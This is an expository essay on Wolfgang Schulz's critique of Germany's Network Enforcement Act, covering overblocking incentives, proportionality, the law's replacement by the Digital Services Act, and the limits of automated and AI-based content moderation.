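# Wolfgang Schulz's critique of Germany's NetzDG and automated content moderation

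## The NetzDG and Schulz's part in the debate

The Network Enforcement Act (*Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetz*, or NetzDG) is a German law on how social networks must deal with criminal content that their users post. It came into force on 1 October 2017 and applied in full from 1 January 2018. Its best-known rule gave large networks 24 hours after a complaint to take down obviously illegal posts. A network with a defective complaints system risked a fine of up to 50 million euros. Wolfgang Schulz, a professor of media law in Hamburg, opposed the law in this form before parliament passed it and kept up his criticism afterwards. He expected overblocking, where platforms trying to remove unlawful content also remove lawful content. He also expected platforms to rely on software that cannot judge the context of a remark. The government worried about the opposite problem, underblocking, where platforms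 leave up unlawful content that users have reported.

### Why Germany made the law

In 2015 large numbers of refugees arrived in Germany, and racist and xenophobic comments spread on social media. The Federal Ministry of Justice set up a task force that year with Google, Facebook and Twitter, and the companies promised to remove, within 24 hours, most of the illegal hate posts reported to them. Two ministries then paid jugendschutz.net, a youth protection body, to check whether the companies kept their promise.

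The test that mattered politically ran for eight weeks in January and February 2017. *Löschung rechtswidriger Hassbeiträge bei Facebook, YouTube und Twitter* (jugendschutz.net, 2017) describes how staff searched by hand for posts that broke two provisions of the criminal code, the ban on incitement to hatred (which covers Holocaust denial) and the ban on the symbols of unconstitutional organisations. They found 540 such posts and reported them from ordinary user accounts that nobody could trace to jugendschutz.net. They checked the posts again after 24 hours, 48 hours and a week. YouTube had deleted or blocked 90% of them, Facebook 39% and Twitter 1%. Half a year earlier, the rate had been 10% for YouTube and 46% for Facebook.

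The second half of the test drew less attention. After a week, jugendschutz.net reported whatever was still online again through privileged channels, first from accredited accounts on YouTube and Twitter and finally by direct e-mail to all three companies. Removal then rose to 93% at Facebook and 100% at YouTube and Twitter. So the companies could recognise and remove this material when a body they trusted reported it, but their handling of ordinary users' complaints had failed. A law about complaints systems was a fairly natural response.

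The test was a limited basis for legislation because it could measure underblocking but not how often platforms delete lawful posts. All 540 posts were criminal in the testers' judgement, and many came from searches for terms such as "Heil Hitler". Bernhard Rohleder of the digital industry association Bitkom complained to parliament that a far-reaching law was based on some 200 cases, in a country whose users publish at least 100 million posts a day. In their bill to the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, the governing parties still cited the figures of 90, 39 and 1% among the reasons why voluntary commitments were not enough. A federal election was due that autumn, and the government feared that hate speech and false news would influence the campaign.

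### One complaint, step by step

Whether the NetzDG applied to a comment that a user in Germany reported in 2018 as apparent incitement to hatred depended first on the platform. The law's full title is *Gesetz zur Verbesserung der Rechtsdurchsetzung in sozialen Netzwerken* (Bundestag, 2017). It covered profit-making platforms on which users share content of any kind, but not journalistic sites, private messaging or platforms for one specific kind of content. Networks with fewer than two million registered users in Germany were exempt from the duties on complaints and reporting.

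The NetzDG covered only complaints alleging that a post fell under one of about twenty criminal offences on a closed list. The list included incitement to hatred, banned symbols, threats, insult, defamation, support for terrorist organisations and the distribution of child sexual abuse material. The law created no new offence of hate speech or fake news. A user could instead report the same post under the platform's community standards, its contractual rules on what people may post, but the NetzDG did not apply to such a report.

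Once a NetzDG complaint arrived, the network had to take note of it without delay and examine the post. Two time limits followed:

- Manifestly unlawful content, whose illegality is obvious, had to go within 24 hours, unless the network had agreed a longer period with the police or prosecutors.
- Any other unlawful content had to go without delay, and as a rule within seven days. The network could take longer if the answer turned on whether a factual claim was true, or on other facts, and it could then ask the author for a statement. It could also take longer if it handed the case to a recognised co-regulatory body and accepted that body's decision as binding.

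Co-regulation means that an industry body decides cases or sets procedures within a legal framework and under state oversight. German lawyers call it regulated self-regulation and know it mainly from the protection of minors. Under the NetzDG, a network could delete a comment everywhere or only block access to it. If it deleted the comment, it had to keep a copy for ten weeks as evidence. In every case it had to tell both the complainant and the author what it had decided and why.

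The NetzDG required any covered network that received more than 100 complaints a year to publish a report in German every six months. The report had to give the number of complaints and removals and the time each took, and describe the training of the people who decided on complaints. The network's management also had to check the handling of complaints every month.

The Federal Office of Justice, an agency under the justice ministry, could impose fines where a network kept no proper procedure, filed a faulty report or left organisational defects in place. A single wrong decision about a comment was not enough. The maximum fine was five million euros for a responsible individual and, under a general rule on corporate fines, 50 million for the company. If the Office wanted to base a fine on the illegality of posts that had stayed online, it was supposed to get a court ruling on those posts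 first. The Bundestag set no fine for removing lawful posts, and much of Schulz's argument about incentives starts from this fact. By April 2018 the Office had received about 400 submissions about poor handling of complaints and had fined nobody.

### Schulz and his three texts

Schulz has held the chair of media law and public law at the University of Hamburg since 2011. He has also been on the board of directors of the Hans-Bredow-Institut, a media research institute in the same city, since 2001, and he is a research director of the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin. In 2016 and 2017, according to HIIG's *Wolfgang Schulz, Prof. Dr*, he chaired the Council of Europe's expert committee on internet intermediaries, which are services, such as social networks and search engines, that carry or organise content made by others. That committee drafted the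 recommendation against which he later assessed the NetzDG, so he was involved in producing the standard he applied.

Schulz makes his case in three main texts. The first is his evidence to the Bundestag's legal affairs committee on 19 June 2017. The second is a HIIG discussion paper, *Regulating Intermediaries to Protect Privacy Online* (2018), which contains most of the legal argument. He wrote the third, *Roles and Responsibilities of Information Intermediaries*, for the Hoover Institution at Stanford in 2019. It uses misinformation as its test case and draws on the first transparency reports. Both papers base their legal argument mainly on the proportionality test, which requires a limit on a right to serve a legitimate aim and be suitable, necessary and not excessive.

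The committee heard ten experts, who each had about five minutes for an opening statement. Ulf Bornemann, a Hamburg prosecutor who spoke for the German Association of Judges, welcomed the bill as a clear signal against hate crime. Christian Mihr of Reporters Without Borders wanted parliament to drop it. Rolf Schwartmann, a media lawyer from Cologne, thought the draft was unconstitutional but easy to fix.

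Schulz began by acknowledging that the bill addressed an important problem. He told the committee that it was not enough to answer that criminal law also applies online. According to the Bundestag's verbatim record, *Wortprotokoll der 153. Sitzung* (2017), he said that communication on platforms differs in its speed, its volume and the frequent anonymity of the original speaker. A court case against an unknown author over a post that thousands have already shared comes too late to help the victim. In the 2018 paper he added that Facebook alone made over 100,000 decisions about content a month in its German version, too many for every dispute to go to court. He therefore objected to the bill's method and was not defending the platforms' freedom to do nothing.

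He then named three effects that he thought the drafters had underestimated. The first was the unintended effect on freedom of expression, since the bill gave platforms reasons to remove lawful posts and to use software to find unlawful ones. The second was that the bill went beyond enforcing existing rights and shifted responsibility for online speech towards the platforms. He thought such a basic decision needed a wider debate than a hurried bill allowed. The third, which no earlier speaker had raised, was the question of who should oversee a law about public communication.

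The coalition amended the bill and passed it before the summer break, with several changes the experts had wanted. The draft had covered any post that matched the outward elements of an offence. The final text excludes posts that were justified, a change Schulz had called imperative. The seven-day limit became a rule with exceptions, much as Schwartmann had suggested. The law also allowed co-regulation, though the industry had not used it by May 2018. The 24-hour limit and the supervisor remained in the final text.

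### Supervision by a ministry's agency

The Federal Office of Justice is subordinate to the justice minister, who is a party politician. Schulz thinks this fits poorly with *Staatsferne* (distance from the state), a principle of German media law. The Federal Constitutional Court guards the independence of the media closely, partly because of how the Nazi dictatorship used what were then new media. In the Hoover paper, Schulz also includes East Germany's state-controlled media in this history.

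Schwartmann disagreed at the hearing. He argued that the law governs procedure, such as how many reviewers a network has, how it trains them and how fast they decide, and that an agency checking such things does not judge opinions. The duty to get a court ruling on disputed posts also supports his position. Schulz conceded that the Office would deal with failures of the system rather than single posts, but he pointed out that it was still a state body acting in the field of public speech. The text of the law gives him some support, because it let the justice ministry, in agreement with three other ministries, write the principles by which the Office opened cases and set fines. No evidence presented at the hearing suggested that a minister would abuse this power, but the objection is to the power itself and does not depend on abuse.

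### The conflict with EU law

Schulz's other objection of this kind concerns the e-Commerce Directive, the EU's basic law on online services, passed in 2000. Under Article 14, a hosting service is not liable for its users' content if it acts "expeditiously" once it knows the content is illegal. Defenders of the NetzDG held that Germany was only enforcing this existing duty. Schulz doubted that a member state may turn "expeditiously" into fixed deadlines of 24 hours and seven days. The directive is meant to give services the same conditions across borders, and different deadlines in each country would defeat that purpose.

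Schulz also argued that even if Germany could set deadlines, it could not impose them on every service. Under the country-of-origin rule in Article 3, a service is regulated by the member state where it is established, which for Facebook, Google and Twitter was Ireland. Article 3(4) allows exceptions, for instance to fight crime. Ulf Buermeyer, a Berlin judge who also spoke at the hearing, relied on that exception to defend the duty to name a contact in Germany for police requests, noting that the exception expressly mentions incitement to hatred. Schulz read it more narrowly, as permitting measures in individual cases but not a general law.

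Two courts later took up the question. On 1 March 2022 the Cologne Administrative Court decided urgent applications by Google and Meta, Facebook's parent company. The applications concerned section 3a of the NetzDG, which parliament had added in 2021. It required networks to pass certain suspected criminal posts, with data about the users, to the Federal Criminal Police Office. The court held that section 3a broke the country-of-origin rule and that Germany had not followed the consultation procedure required for an exception. It also found that the Federal Office of Justice, which takes instructions from the ministry, lacked the independence that EU law requires of regulators of video-sharing platforms. This finding was close to Schulz's point about supervision, though it rested on different legal grounds. The case did not cover the deletion deadlines of 2017.

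On 9 November 2023, the EU Court of Justice settled a dispute over how to read Article 3(4). It held in case C-376/22 that a member state may not use the exception to place general and abstract duties on a whole category of services established elsewhere in the EU. Schulz had written essentially the same thing in 2018. The case concerned an Austrian law on communication platforms, so the court did not rule on the NetzDG, but the NetzDG's deadlines would probably have failed the same test for companies based in Ireland. Schulz was therefore right about the competence to legislate, but the judgment does not settle whether he was right about deletion.

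### Replacement by the Digital Services Act

The NetzDG was already nearing its end by the time of that judgment. The government published its official evaluation of the law in 2020, and parliament revised the law in June 2021. Among other things, the revision added a counter-notification procedure, which lets users have a removal decision reviewed and the post restored. The EU then adopted the Digital Services Act (DSA), a regulation that sets uniform duties for online platforms in all member states and leaves little room for national rules on the same matters. Most of the NetzDG could no longer apply once the DSA took full effect on 17 February 2024, as parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, explains in *Zur gesetzlichen Regulierung sozialer Medien* (2026).

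The German Digital Services Act (*Digitale-Dienste-Gesetz*) of 6 May 2024 adapted national law to the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), and the legislation that introduced it repealed the NetzDG's complaints procedure and reporting duty. The Federal Network Agency now coordinates enforcement of the DSA in Germany. Part of the NetzDG is still in force. Networks based outside the EU must name someone in Germany who can receive court papers or face a fine of up to five million euros, according to the Federal Office of Justice's *Enforcement of the Law in Social Networks*. Users can serve papers on that person when they sue to have a deleted post restored.

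## Why Schulz expected platforms to remove lawful posts

Schulz's prediction of overblocking assumes that platforms want to keep their costs down and that the law makes them judge a great many posts quickly. It does not depend on platforms disliking controversial speech. *Probleme und Potenziale des NetzDG* (Schulz, Kettemann and Heldt, 2019) contains the fullest version of the argument, a revised reprint of his 2018 paper.

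### From complaint to deletion

Schulz's argument starts with the volume of decisions platforms make. He again relies on Facebook's figure of 100,000 a month, here given as takedowns for defamation and hate speech alone. The figure supports his argument less than it appears to, because Facebook counted only 886 NetzDG complaints in the first half of 2018 and so must have made nearly all decisions on that scale under its community standards. YouTube is a better example because it reportedly received more than 160,000 NetzDG complaints in the second half of 2018, or roughly 870 a day.

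A network has to check every reported post to find out which are manifestly unlawful. Schulz doubts that many are, because few kinds of content are illegal whatever the circumstances. His standard example of such content is child sexual abuse material. Experts at the 2017 hearing disagreed about the "manifestly unlawful" test. Schwartmann thought it workable, because a post is obviously illegal if five competent people all find it so. He said administrative staff routinely make similar judgements about official acts. Bernd Holznagel, a media lawyer from Münster, counted only about eight offences on the list where illegality could be obvious, and insult was not one of them.

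Schulz's own answer that day was more cautious than his later papers. According to the Bundestag's record, he compared the task with the "right to be forgotten", under which search engines weigh a person's privacy against the public's interest in information. Search engines had done this by developing internal rules and precedents, and he did not rule out that social networks could do the same. But he thought their task might be harder than judging an official act, because German constitutional law requires anyone who judges a statement to consider its context.

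Suppose a restaurant owner reports a Facebook comment as defamatory because it says he "cheats his waiters". The reviewer first has to work out what the comment means. It is an accusation if it was posted below a former waiter's account of unpaid overtime, but probably a joke if it was posted below a report on the staff football match. If two readings are equally possible, the reviewer must assume the one that freedom of speech protects.

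Next, the reviewer has to decide whether the comment states a fact or an opinion. "Cheats" could be a factual claim that the owner withholds wages he owes, or an opinion that he pays shamefully little. Article 5 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, always covers opinions. It covers a statement of fact only if the statement helps people form opinions, and it does not cover deliberate or evident falsehoods. Schulz points out that even courts may disagree about whether a sentence states a fact or an opinion.

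If the comment is a claim of fact, the case depends on whether it is true. A court would hear the owner and the waiter, read the wage slips and perhaps question other staff. Facebook's reviewer has only the comment, the thread around it and the owner's complaint. Schulz says in his Hoover paper that platforms lack the adversarial process courts use to gather evidence. He also cites signs that platforms found insult, slander and defamation harder to handle than incitement to hatred, perhaps because deciding those cases often requires hearing both sides.

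The NetzDG let networks ask a post's author for a statement before deciding whether to remove it. In *Evaluation des NetzDG*, his official 2020 evaluation for the justice ministry, the law professor Martin Eifert found that networks seldom did so. In the first half of 2019, Twitter received about 499,000 complaints and asked users for a statement 17 times, while YouTube never asked for one.

The reviewer can then investigate the complaint, which takes time, or immediately delete the post or reject the complaint. Schulz concludes that a rational provider will take down any reported post if in doubt, just to save costs. But saving costs doesn't fully explain this, because rejecting every complaint unread is just as cheap. Twitter had apparently done something close to that in early 2017, when it removed 1% of the posts in the jugendschutz.net test. Deletion is cheaper than rejection only if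 the law penalizes platforms for keeping unlawful posts but not for removing lawful ones.

### Eifert's reply on incentives

Eifert denies that the NetzDG is one-sided in this way. He argues that even without the law, networks would have a commercial reason to avoid both mistakes, because they earn money from having many users and a reputation for suppressing opinions or tolerating hate would harm them. But critics can find a post that a network wrongly keeps, while a wrongful deletion becomes known only if the post's author makes it public. Eifert therefore accepts that networks lean slightly towards deletion, but he attributes this to the market rather than the law.

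He then argues that the NetzDG does not add to this incentive. Fines apply only to systemic failures, and in his reading, a procedure that systematically removes too much is as improper as one that removes too little. Under the justice ministry's March 2018 guidelines on fines, a network is not at fault if the legal position remains doubtful after reasonable efforts. The guidelines' examples of doubtful cases include contradictory rulings by lower courts, harsh words in political disputes and satire on the edge of criminality. If Facebook's trained reviewers cannot tell whether the restaurant owner cheats his waiters, Facebook can leave the comment up without risking a fine.

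Schulz himself notes in the 2018 paper that only systematic failure leads to fines. This is a good argument against the claim that platforms will delete whatever is doubtful, but he does not return to it when he works out what a rational provider would do.

Eifert's reply has gaps, some of which he acknowledges. The guidelines do not rule out fines for overblocking, but the only mistake they describe is underblocking. Several other legal scholars read the law as punishing underblocking alone. A company lawyer who consulted the guidelines in 2018 would have found little reason to worry about removing lawful posts. The Office's monitoring had the same focus. From 2019 a contractor searched for unlawful posts, reported them and recorded what the networks did. This method can detect when a network leaves up unlawful posts, but not when it removes lawful ones.

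Eifert also finds it plausible that the threat of fines led networks to delete more under their community standards, although he had no material to test this. This could happen because, by his account, some networks think the NetzDG and its fines no longer apply once they remove a post under their own rules. Networks that check their own rules first also have to finish that check within 24 hours, or they may miss the statutory deadline. So the comment about the waiters could disappear within a day under a rule against harassment, without anyone asking whether it was true. Eifert welcomes stricter enforcement of community standards because he thinks they serve the same goals as the law, but lawful comments are still lost when networks remove them under their own rules.

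Schulz's point about the difficulty of the task still stands. Eifert agrees that fitting posts to the listed offences is often very hard, and not only for laypeople. He also suggests that parliament consider requiring networks to hear the author when a case is not obvious. But the conclusion that deletion is always the cheapest option goes too far, since networks could keep doubtful posts without a fine and rejected most NetzDG complaints. The weaker claim that remains is that platforms already had some reason to prefer deletion and that the NetzDG probably strengthened it, mainly through community standards.

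### From incentive to interference

Even if platforms delete lawful posts, it is not obvious that the state has violated anyone's rights. Facebook is a private company, and on the classical view only the state can interfere with fundamental rights. The NetzDG also imposes duties only on platforms, not on their users.

Schulz uses the modern definition of an interference, which is any state act that makes it impossible or substantially more difficult to exercise a right. On this definition, a law interferes with freedom of expression if its incentives are likely to lead a rational platform to delete lawful speech, even though a company employee carries out the deletion. He applies this to Article 5 of the Basic Law, Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 11 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, though the Charter binds member states only when they apply EU law.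 The state can justify an interference by passing the proportionality test, so not every interference is a violation.

The test is complicated here because Schulz counts five parties whose rights are at stake:

- the victim of the post, who may or may not be the person who complained
- the platform
- the author of an illegal post that the platform takes down
- the author of a lawful post that the platform wrongly takes down
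- the people who would have read the post

In the restaurant case, only the owner and Facebook are sure to take part before the decision. The comment's author usually learns of the decision afterwards, and readers may never know the comment existed. Facebook has freedom of speech for its own statements, but lawyers dispute whether this also protects running a platform or selecting posts for a news feed. Schulz leaves that question open.

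At the first stage of the test, Schulz asks whether the law has a legitimate aim. Enforcing the criminal law clearly is one, and he accepts that limiting the effects of crimes may be another. He objects that the government's explanatory memorandum opens instead with the need to maintain a culture of political debate. He finds this wish understandable, given the rise of right-wing populism at the time, but thinks it cannot justify limits on a fundamental right. In the Hoover paper he appeals to John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows the state to use coercion to prevent harm to others, so keeping debate civil is not enough. The revised version of the 2018 paper adds, as an exception, that the state might step in if there were a structural risk to the freedom and openness of debate itself.

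This objection is weaker than the others because the NetzDG covered only listed crimes and so had a legitimate aim, whichever aim its memorandum put first. The objection would be stronger if the law had in practice made platforms remove rude but lawful posts under their own rules, which again depends on what platforms deleted.

Schulz concludes that measures which lead to hasty judgements or automated moderation will fail the test, because platforms lack the necessary knowledge and the technology is not good enough. He does not work through the later stages of the test one by one, and he does not establish how much lawful speech platforms would remove. This matters because a strong incentive to delete doubtful posts would easily count as making speech "substantially more difficult", while the slight incentive Eifert describes might not. In 2019 Schulz conceded that there was not enough data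 to show overblocking, but he still thought there was a good case, based on prediction, that the law infringed freedom of speech.

### The safeguards he proposed

The proportionality test also requires that no milder measure would work equally well, so Schulz's alternatives matter. Holznagel had told the committee that the draft gave platforms reasons to delete posts but none to examine them or restore those wrongly blocked. Schulz expressly shared Holznagel's constitutional concerns. Several of their proposals would have changed the consequences a platform faced for a wrong decision.

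Schulz suggested that a complaint should count only if the complainant gives some substance to it. The restaurant owner, for instance, would have to say that he pays full wages and can prove it. This would reduce the number of cases and give reviewers information to assess. Parliament did not include this threshold in the law. It required the complaints procedure to be easy to recognise, directly reachable and always available, which makes complaining easier but does not improve the quality of complaints. YouTube later explained that it had not asked authors for statements because most complaints were unsubstantiated.

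Schulz also wanted a procedure for restoring posts that turn out to be lawful. But because platforms generally have no legal duty to carry anyone's posts, he thought a right to restoration could only put users back where they would have been without the complaint. Ulf Buermeyer, the Berlin judge, warned that even this would create a new claim in civil law and intrude considerably on the platforms' freedom of contract. The 2017 law required no second review. Some networks rechecked decisions voluntarily, and one of them told Eifert that this changed the outcome in under 1% of cases.

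Parliament added the counter-notification procedure only in the amendment of June 2021. The complainant and the author each had two weeks to ask for a review by someone who had not made the first decision. This gave users a second decision but no general right to be published, which is close to what Schulz had described four years earlier. It also made wrongful deletion a little more work for the platform, which now had to deal with authors who objected. The procedure could do little for a comment in an ongoing argument because, as Buermeyer had told the committee, a post on a social network is practically yesterday's news after 24 hours.

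Co-regulation had the most support of any proposal at the hearing. Schulz called it a less intensive intervention that would keep the state at a distance, and he pointed to its record in the protection of minors, where an industry body monitors companies and imposes sanctions while the state regulator steps back. His institute had studied such systems across Europe and found that they can be very effective if lawmakers design them well, but he doubted that parliament could do this in a hurry. The Bundestag adopted only a small part of the model used to protect minors, the option of passing difficult cases to a recognised body.

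For the law's first two years, when the networks were setting up their routines, no such body existed, so they had nowhere to send a case like the restaurant owner's. The FSM (Freiwillige Selbstkontrolle Multimedia-Diensteanbieter), an industry association that already did this work in the protection of minors, applied for recognition in December 2018, and the Office granted it in January 2020. Networks blamed the delay on unclear rules and on an Office unwilling to talk. The Office blamed the networks, which had repeatedly asked for more time to consult their headquarters in the United States. Two large companies took part at the start, and another network told Eifert that it would not use the option. By June 2020 the FSM had issued three known decisions.

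In the Hoover paper, Schulz added that the speed of removal should depend on the danger. Platforms should act at once where, for example, a false allegation could lead a violent mob to attack a vulnerable group. In less serious cases they should use a slower procedure with human reviewers, and should hear the parties or consult outside fact-checkers if they lack enough information themselves. Holznagel had made a similar proposal in 2017, with short deadlines for only a few offences, but the Bundestag kept the same deadlines for every offence on the list.

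Schulz measures the NetzDG against Recommendation CM/Rec(2018)2. A Council of Europe committee he chaired drafted it, and the organisation's Committee of Ministers adopted it in 2018. Under paragraph 1.3.2, state authorities should obtain an order from a court, or from another independent authority whose decisions a court can review, before they demand the restriction of content. The exceptions are urgent cases and content that is illegal in any context, such as child sexual abuse material. The paragraph fits the NetzDG only loosely, because under that law users complained about posts and the networks decided whether to remove them, without any authority demanding the removal of a particular post.

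Paragraph 1.3.7 fits much better. It allows states to hold platforms co-responsible if they do not act quickly once they know of illegal content. But states should not design complaint procedures in a way that encourages the removal of legal content, "for example due to inappropriately short timeframes". Complaints should contain enough information for the platform to act on, and the author should learn of a restriction as early as possible. The NetzDG met the last requirement by making networks inform authors of their decisions, but it did not require informative complaints. The paragraph leaves open whether 24 hours is "inappropriately short".

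The recommendation carries more weight than a scholar's opinion because the Committee of Ministers represents the governments of the member states, including Germany's. But it is not binding, and it does not independently confirm Schulz's view, because he was working on it himself, as he told the Bundestag in June 2017.

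## Automated filtering and the problem of context

Schulz also predicted that platforms would automate part of the work. According to the Bundestag's record, he told the 2017 hearing that algorithms could not yet recognise irony or critical references well enough for this. Because the NetzDG never required filtering, his prediction depends on whether the law's other duties made it attractive to platforms. The harm he feared depends on how well the software recognises context.

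### How complaint duties can lead to filters

The obvious reason to automate moderation is the volume of complaints. In its first draft of the law, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Verbesserung der Rechtsdurchsetzung in sozialen Netzwerken* (2017), the justice ministry (BMJV) estimated that social networks received at least 500,000 complaints a year from Germany about hate crime. By Eifert's count, the networks received about 806,000 NetzDG complaints in the first half of 2019 alone. Software can sort these complaints by putting likely Holocaust denial first and grouping complaints about the same post. A person may still make the decision, but Schulz warned in his 2018 paper that even partly automated flagging can strongly affect the outcome. A reviewer with a 24-hour limit has some reason to accept the software's classification.

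If hundreds of users post the same picture and other users report each post, the network must handle hundreds of complaints, each with its own deadline. A program that recognises the picture lets the network decide once and apply that decision to every copy.

A platform can also filter posts before anyone complains. The NetzDG's deadlines and its duty to give reasons applied only after a complaint, so a post that software had already removed under the community standards did not trigger them. Eifert thinks that the networks that checked reported posts against their own rules first did so partly to limit the number of cases with special duties under the NetzDG. Filtering at upload would reduce that number further.

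These are reasons to filter, but they do not show that the NetzDG caused any particular filter. Schulz himself notes that platforms already used software to detect child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and copyright infringement.

### The duty that parliament dropped

Early versions of the law came much closer to requiring filters. Under the ministry's draft of March 2017, a complaints procedure had to ensure the removal of all copies of an unlawful post on the platform and "effective measures" against anyone storing it there again. The final law included neither duty.

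| Version | Copies already on the platform | New uploads of the same content |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry draft, March 2017 | Remove or block all without delay | Take effective measures against them |
| Coalition bill, heard on 19 June 2017 | Remove or block all without delay | No duty |
| Law as passed on 30 June 2017 | No duty | No duty |

At the hearing, Christian Mihr of Reporters Without Borders criticised the duty to remove copies, which was still in the bill. He said that it amounted to a duty to install content filters, since a network can hardly find every copy by hand, and that the bill did not say how such filters should work. He gave the example of a journalist who writes about the Islamic State and shares images of its symbols. The symbols are banned, but press freedom protects the report. A filter that detects only the symbols would remove both the propaganda and the journalism.

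Ulf Buermeyer, the Berlin judge, compared the problem of reposted content to the Hydra, because a far-right agitator can repost the same material after each deletion. He wanted more prosecutions instead of filters, but with the duty dropped, victims of a widely shared smear would still have to find and report every copy themselves.

Schulz's 2018 paper, as reprinted by Schulz and colleagues, correctly says that lawmakers removed the duty to prevent new uploads. It then says that the law in force still requires platforms to detect and remove similar content, which automated systems do best. The Bundesregierung (2020), Germany's federal government, contradicted this in its report to parliament on the law, saying that the NetzDG did not force networks to search for violations and only obliged them to check the specific posts that users reported.

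The government is right. The Bundestag's *Änderungsantrag der Fraktionen der CDU/CSU und SPD* (2017), a committee paper of 27 June, sets the bill beside the amended text and marks the item on copies as deleted. The amendment also narrowed the first item on the list, which now required networks to check the content reported in the complaint rather than simply "the content". Schulz's sentence roughly fits the bill he had discussed eight days earlier, although even the bill mentioned only copies, not similar content. Correcting the mistake removes the only direct legal duty to search from his case, but it does not affect his argument about incentives, which is the one he had made at the hearing.

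A duty to look for similar posts can still arise outside the NetzDG. In October 2019 the EU Court of Justice decided a case that the Austrian politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek had brought against Facebook. It held that once a national court has found a statement illegal, it may order a platform to remove identical posts or posts with essentially the same message. Any differences must be small enough that the platform can use automated search tools and need not assess each post afresh. The court thus limited the duty to what it thought software could do. But a post may quote the illegal statement to condemn it, so even this narrow order can lead to the removal of lawful speech.

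### The refugee's selfie

Schulz's main example is a selfie that a Syrian refugee took with Angela Merkel, then the German chancellor. Right-wing groups spread the picture with the false claim that the man was involved in terrorism, and the post went viral. Many people who discussed the smear also used the picture.

A filter that removes every post combining this picture with the word "terrorist" would catch the original smear. But it would overblock, also removing a newspaper's correction that the man is not a terrorist, a user's complaint about the people calling him one, and the man's own denial. A clear refutation has to repeat the accusation, so the clearest corrections are the most likely to be removed. The same filter would underblock, because a smear that calls him "Merkel's bomber" avoids the word and would stay up.

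In the 2018 paper, this example is a thought experiment about what such a filter would do. In the 2019 Hoover paper, Schulz reports that platforms actually removed some posts calling the refugee a terrorist, along with posts that cited the false story to criticise it. He does not say that a filter made those decisions, and human reviewers can make the same mistake. He also places the episode before the NetzDG, so it is not evidence of the law's effects. The example best illustrates why a picture and a keyword are not enough to identify an unlawful statement.

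The refugee asked the Würzburg Regional Court for an interim order to make Facebook search for the posts, and the court refused in March 2017. One reason was that the parties disagreed about whether Facebook could find such posts without excessive technical effort, a question the court thought would need expert evidence in full proceedings. The court had therefore treated the state of the technology as legally relevant before Schulz used the case.

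### Proportionality and the state of the art

Schulz argues that the proportionality of a measure depends on the technical state of the art. He reasons that if a law leads platforms to use software that cannot judge context, the software will remove lawful statements, and the law will interfere with free speech more than its aim can justify. He says that ordinary regulation often depends on technical standards in this way, but that the constitutionality of a law rarely does.

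A law could therefore fail the proportionality test in 2018 and pass it years later with the same wording, because the software had improved. Schulz allows for this when he writes that technical means are "not yet available", but he leaves open which software counts. Platforms may run cheaper software than the best system in a laboratory, so a court would have to look at what they use or what the law obliges them to use. It would also have to compare that software fairly with human reviewers, who misread irony too when they are tired and have a long queue. Software that made fewer such mistakes than they do would reduce the interference even if it remained imperfect.

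Schulz makes an exception for content that is illegal in any context, such as child sexual abuse material. The usual technique suits this task because a program computes a digital fingerprint of an image that people have already judged illegal, then searches for matches. It does not have to interpret the image or the text around it, since no caption could make the image lawful. The case for the exception is weaker with software that classifies new images, which must first determine what an image shows.

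Platforms use similar tools against terrorist material, but it does not fit the exception. German criminal law allows people to show banned symbols in news reporting, research, art and civic education, so Mihr's journalist acts lawfully. Under the Council of Europe recommendation that Schulz's committee drafted, platforms should provide human review where appropriate, because automated tools have a limited ability to assess context, and blocking identical content should not prevent its legitimate use elsewhere.

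### What better models can fix

By 2019 Schulz had refined his position to distinguish between decisions a platform can make from its own information and decisions that need outside facts or a hearing. This distinction has held up better than his statements about software.

Schulz wrote both papers before large language models came into wide use. The Hoover paper says that automated systems lack the cognitive abilities of human reviewers and cannot reliably detect irony or other double meanings. This is out of date as a general statement about technology. A current model can process the selfie, the text and the thread below it, and can usually tell a correction from the smear it quotes. Platforms can also instruct it to apply the German rule that, of two equally possible readings, the lawful one prevails. The filter in Schulz's example fails because it looks only for a picture and a word,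 and platforms no longer have to use filters like that.

Some of the context needed to judge a post is not on the platform at all. In the 2018 paper, Schulz observes that social media let strangers watch conversations whose social rules they do not know, as if everyone could listen in at the pub table. An insult between old friends may look exactly like one between enemies, and if nothing in the thread shows which it is, a better reader will be little better at telling them apart.

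Even for posts that a model classifies accurately, the acceptable error rate depends on where a platform uses the model. Suppose a model catches 95% of unlawful posts and wrongly flags 2% of lawful ones. If a platform runs it on 100,000 reported posts, of which 15,000 are unlawful, it flags 14,250 unlawful posts and 1,700 lawful ones, so about 11% of the flagged posts are lawful. If the platform runs it on 100,000 ordinary uploads, of which 100 are unlawful, it flags 95 unlawful posts and 1,998 lawful ones, so more than 95% of the flagged posts are lawful.

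The model performs equally well on reported posts and on all uploads, but users have already searched for the reported posts, while almost all uploads are harmless. A lower error rate helps, but the volume of posts on social media offsets much of the gain. At the hearing, the industry association Bitkom mentioned 100 million posts a day. At that volume, a model that wrongly removed one lawful post in 10,000 would still remove about 10,000 a day. The state of the art may therefore justify software that helps with complaints well before it justifies software that deletes uploads without a complaint. Schulz does not make this distinction, but it follows from his test.

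### What better models cannot find out

A model cannot determine whether an accusation is true just by interpreting the text correctly. It may correctly classify the comment about the restaurant owner as a serious accusation rather than a joke, but it still has no information about what he paid his waiters.

The selfie lies in between. Journalists could investigate whether the police suspected the man of terrorism, and once they had published the answer, a model with web access could find it. Better systems can therefore do part of the work that Schulz assigned to outside fact-checkers. They do worst in the first hours of a rumour, before anyone has checked it, which is also when quick removal would help the victim most.

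Software could also make hearings cheaper. It can write to the author, ask for evidence, pass the answer to the complainant and summarise the dispute for a reviewer. But even a more capable model cannot supply the missing information when someone does not reply. Eifert reports that in the first half of 2019 Reddit had six cases in which the law would have allowed it to ask the author for a statement. It did not ask, because the complainants had not replied to its questions.

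Progress in AI has considerably weakened Schulz's objection to the technology. His objection that platforms lack the necessary knowledge remains strong for defamation and other disputes about facts, where a confidently worded and well-reasoned decision from a model may hide how little anyone has established. That objection has lost more force for incitement to hatred and banned symbols, because the words and images often contain most of what a reviewer needs.

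### Removals without a complaint

Eifert found that on some platforms, the companies' own search algorithms led to a considerable share of removals under the community standards, without a user report. This supports Schulz's expectation that platforms would rely on software, but it is harder to establish that the law was responsible, because the NetzDG did not require these searches. The companies ran them under their own rules, which were often written for the whole world. A post that breaks such rules usually disappears everywhere, whereas networks generally blocked a post only in Germany if it broke only German law.

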